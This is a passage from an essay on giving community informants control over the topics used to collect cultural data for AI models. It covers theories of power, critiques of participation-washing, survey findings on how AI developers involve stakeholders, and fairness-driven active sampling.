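Accuracy is only one part of the case for control. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American sociologists who studied cities tended to find that a small elite held power, while political scientists found that many groups shared it. The political scientists mostly looked at who got their way in actual decisions. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, argued that this approach misses half of the subject. People also exercise power when they uphold values and procedures that help "keep certain issues out of the public domain". When this works best, the issue never reaches a decision that a researcher could observe.

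Bachrach and Baratz give an example from New Haven, Connecticut, where the political scientist Robert Dahl had concluded that a commission had almost no power because it neither started nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. They reply that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose.

The same problem arises when an informant never objects to a list of topics. Her override rate of zero doesn't show whether the list suited her or she thought it wasn't her place to change it. Bachrach and Baratz add that people who dominate in this way may not know it, because nobody has seriously challenged them. A researcher who asks about gifts at Idul Fitri but leaves out forgiveness probably doesn't mean to misrepresent the holiday, but the dataset will still describe it as an exchange of gift envelopes.

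*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the idea is hard to use in research, partly because it doesn't separate covert control from a more general bias in a system. This criticism is fair for studies of city politics, where the evidence is often missing, but it matters less for datasets, because researchers can keep the original list, the proposals and the reasons for each deletion. For example, comparing the public's proposals for Anthropic's model with the statements that survived moderation could show what the researchers had taken off the agenda.

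A second argument for informant control is that people have a claim to say what matters about them. If control were useful only because it makes data more accurate, researchers with a program that perfectly predicted which topics a community would choose would have no reason to ask anyone. Many people would probably feel that the community had still lost something, as a family might if a stranger wrote an accurate history of it without asking which events to include. This intuition seems strongest when a model will describe the community to outsiders or advise its members. It is weaker when the data only helps a model use the right word for a food parcel.

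However, the claim belongs to the community, and the informant is only one member of it. If a freelancer in Jakarta chooses every topic, she gains power that the researcher had, but the other members gain none. The argument therefore supports giving informants control only if other members can add to or reject the topics they choose.

### Objections to giving informants more control

Choosing the topics takes more of informants' time. In the invented project, answering on a freely chosen topic took more than three times as long as answering a prepared question. Pay makes up for this when the informants would otherwise be looking for work, but not when they are the few people who know a ceremony well and researchers from several projects want to interview them. Voluntary groups, like the health organisations that advised Samiksha, may have only a few hours to give.

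Consultation can also be for show. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label photographs to prove to a website that they are human are doing work, usually without pay or a real choice. Consultation means short projects, such as workshops, after which the designers have no further commitment to the participants. Participation as justice requires long partnerships that benefit both sides. When cities began to require workshops before approving building projects, some workshops were held only for show, and the experts ignored what people told them.

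By this standard, Culture Explorer's informants did paid work, however freely they chose their topics, because they had no continuing say over the models. Sloane and colleagues also point out that companies want their products to spread far beyond where they were developed, which dilutes the original participants' contributions. *Power to the People?* (2022), an article on participatory AI, gives an earlier example. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American companies involved office workers in designing office technology. The products improved, but the workers who took part did not necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain more power.

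This is a good argument against empty consultation, but not against giving informants control. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) cites Sherry Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks arrangements by how much power they give citizens. A project could show how much power it gives informants by publishing every topic they proposed and what happened to it. If they proposed 50 topics and none changed the questions or the training data, the consultation was empty.

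The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a community may prefer a good result to a long process. Parents who want sound advice about a feverish child may not care who chose the topics, and asking them to attend six meetings for their own empowerment would be presumptuous. But someone still has to find out whether they care. Researchers can offer a draft list of topics that members can accept, cut or extend in an hour. Members who accept the list have still exercised control. They also need the right to reopen it after seeing the results, because it is hard to judge whether a result is good without knowing what it leaves out.

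### What AI companies do

Kallina, Bohné and Singh compared official advice with what companies do in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). They read 56 documents from 29 organisations that publish guidance on responsible AI, surveyed 130 people who develop AI systems, and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to rebalance decision-making power. Only 11% of the developers gave a similar reason, that it would give agency to the people a system affects. The most common reason was to understand people's needs (58%).

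Companies mostly consulted people who might use or buy the product. Typical users took part in 58% of cases and the general public in 4%, although 28% of developers said their system affected the public. People affected by the system who didn't use it took part in 11% of cases, although 32% of developers said such people existed. Developers were no more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

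The usual methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which take place after someone has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective together with users or other affected people. Nearly all said that their own or a customer's management had set it. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Outsiders could therefore influence the interface, but only after the objective had been set.

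The survey covered AI products in general, not projects that collect values and norms, and the participants were mostly men in the United Kingdom. They knew it was about involving stakeholders, so they were probably more interested in the subject than other developers, and practice elsewhere may well be worse. A law requiring companies to consult people about objectives might still have some effect, because the 28% of developers who involved others to meet legal requirements ranked this, on average, as the second most important reason.

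### Combining the methods

A project can combine methods. A fixed core of questions lets researchers compare communities, a reserved share of free topics lets informants raise what the researchers missed, and questions selected using the model's uncertainty fill gaps quickly. With the times from the invented project, 300 core questions, 300 free ones and 400 selected by the model would take about 98 hours and cost $1,970. The free questions would make up 30% of the items but take just over half of the time, so a manager trying to save time would probably cut them first.

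Informants should choose their own topics before they see the core questions, which might otherwise suggest what to write about. Other members of the community can then say whether they recognise each new custom and how important it is. The confirmed customs go into a test set, and the model can generate further questions where it does badly, including questions about topics it would never have proposed, such as a harvest ceremony.

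Researchers can also direct the model's share towards the people it serves worst. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that repeatedly measures the model's error for each group on a set of test examples, draws a new example from the group with the highest error, and trains the model on it. Unlike the formula for splitting examples between topics, this method doesn't require estimating in advance how quickly each error will fall.

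Abernethy and colleagues proved that the method approaches the lowest possible error for the worst-off group in simple models such as linear regression. In an experiment on hospital readmissions with about 100,000 records, it reduced errors for the two oldest age groups. On two smaller datasets, the worst group's error fell while the errors of other groups typically rose. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although a small one also improved for its worst group. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, study a version that builds the training set from nothing, which is closer to collecting answers from informants. But Abernethy and colleagues say an assumption behind the 2021 paper's proof often fails in practice.

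A common criticism is that one group can absorb all the effort because its examples are especially hard to learn. Abernethy and colleagues respond with a setting, $p$. With probability $p$ the program draws from the whole population, and otherwise it draws from the worst-off group. If $p$ is 0.25 and a group with 5% of the population stays the worst served throughout, it would get about

$$400\times(0.75+0.25\times 0.05)=305$$

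of the model's 400 questions, compared with 20 if all of them were random.

This precaution matters most in divided communities. If half of a group disagrees with the other half, the model will keep giving "wrong" answers however many questions the group's members answer, so the group will still look badly served. Researchers should therefore check for consensus before they spend more on the group. They also need members of the group to judge the test answers. Otherwise, extra sampling could train the model more thoroughly on an outsider's mistakes.

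Nobody seems to have tested this combination as a whole, so any division of informants' time between the methods is a guess, but an equal one is a reasonable start. After each round, researchers could move time towards the method that corrects important errors fastest, while keeping a minimum for free topics regardless of efficiency. The right balance also depends on what the data is for.

| Purpose | How to choose the topics | What informants should be able to change | A suitable measure of efficiency |
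|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing societies | Mostly a fixed core, plus a few free topics that can enter the next edition | Translations, "doesn't apply here", and proposals for the next edition | Cost per comparable answer |
| Filling knowledge gaps | Free topics first, then the model's questions, with extra ones for the worst-served group | Seed topics, wording and follow-up questions | New answers per hour on important subjects |
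| Writing principles for a model | Members propose and vote, with separate sessions for minorities | The proposals, the grounds for rejecting them, and the final text | Hours per principle that changes the model's behaviour |
| Testing a service | Questions from users and other affected people, plus a random sample of real use | The situations tested and what counts as a good answer | Serious failures found per hour |
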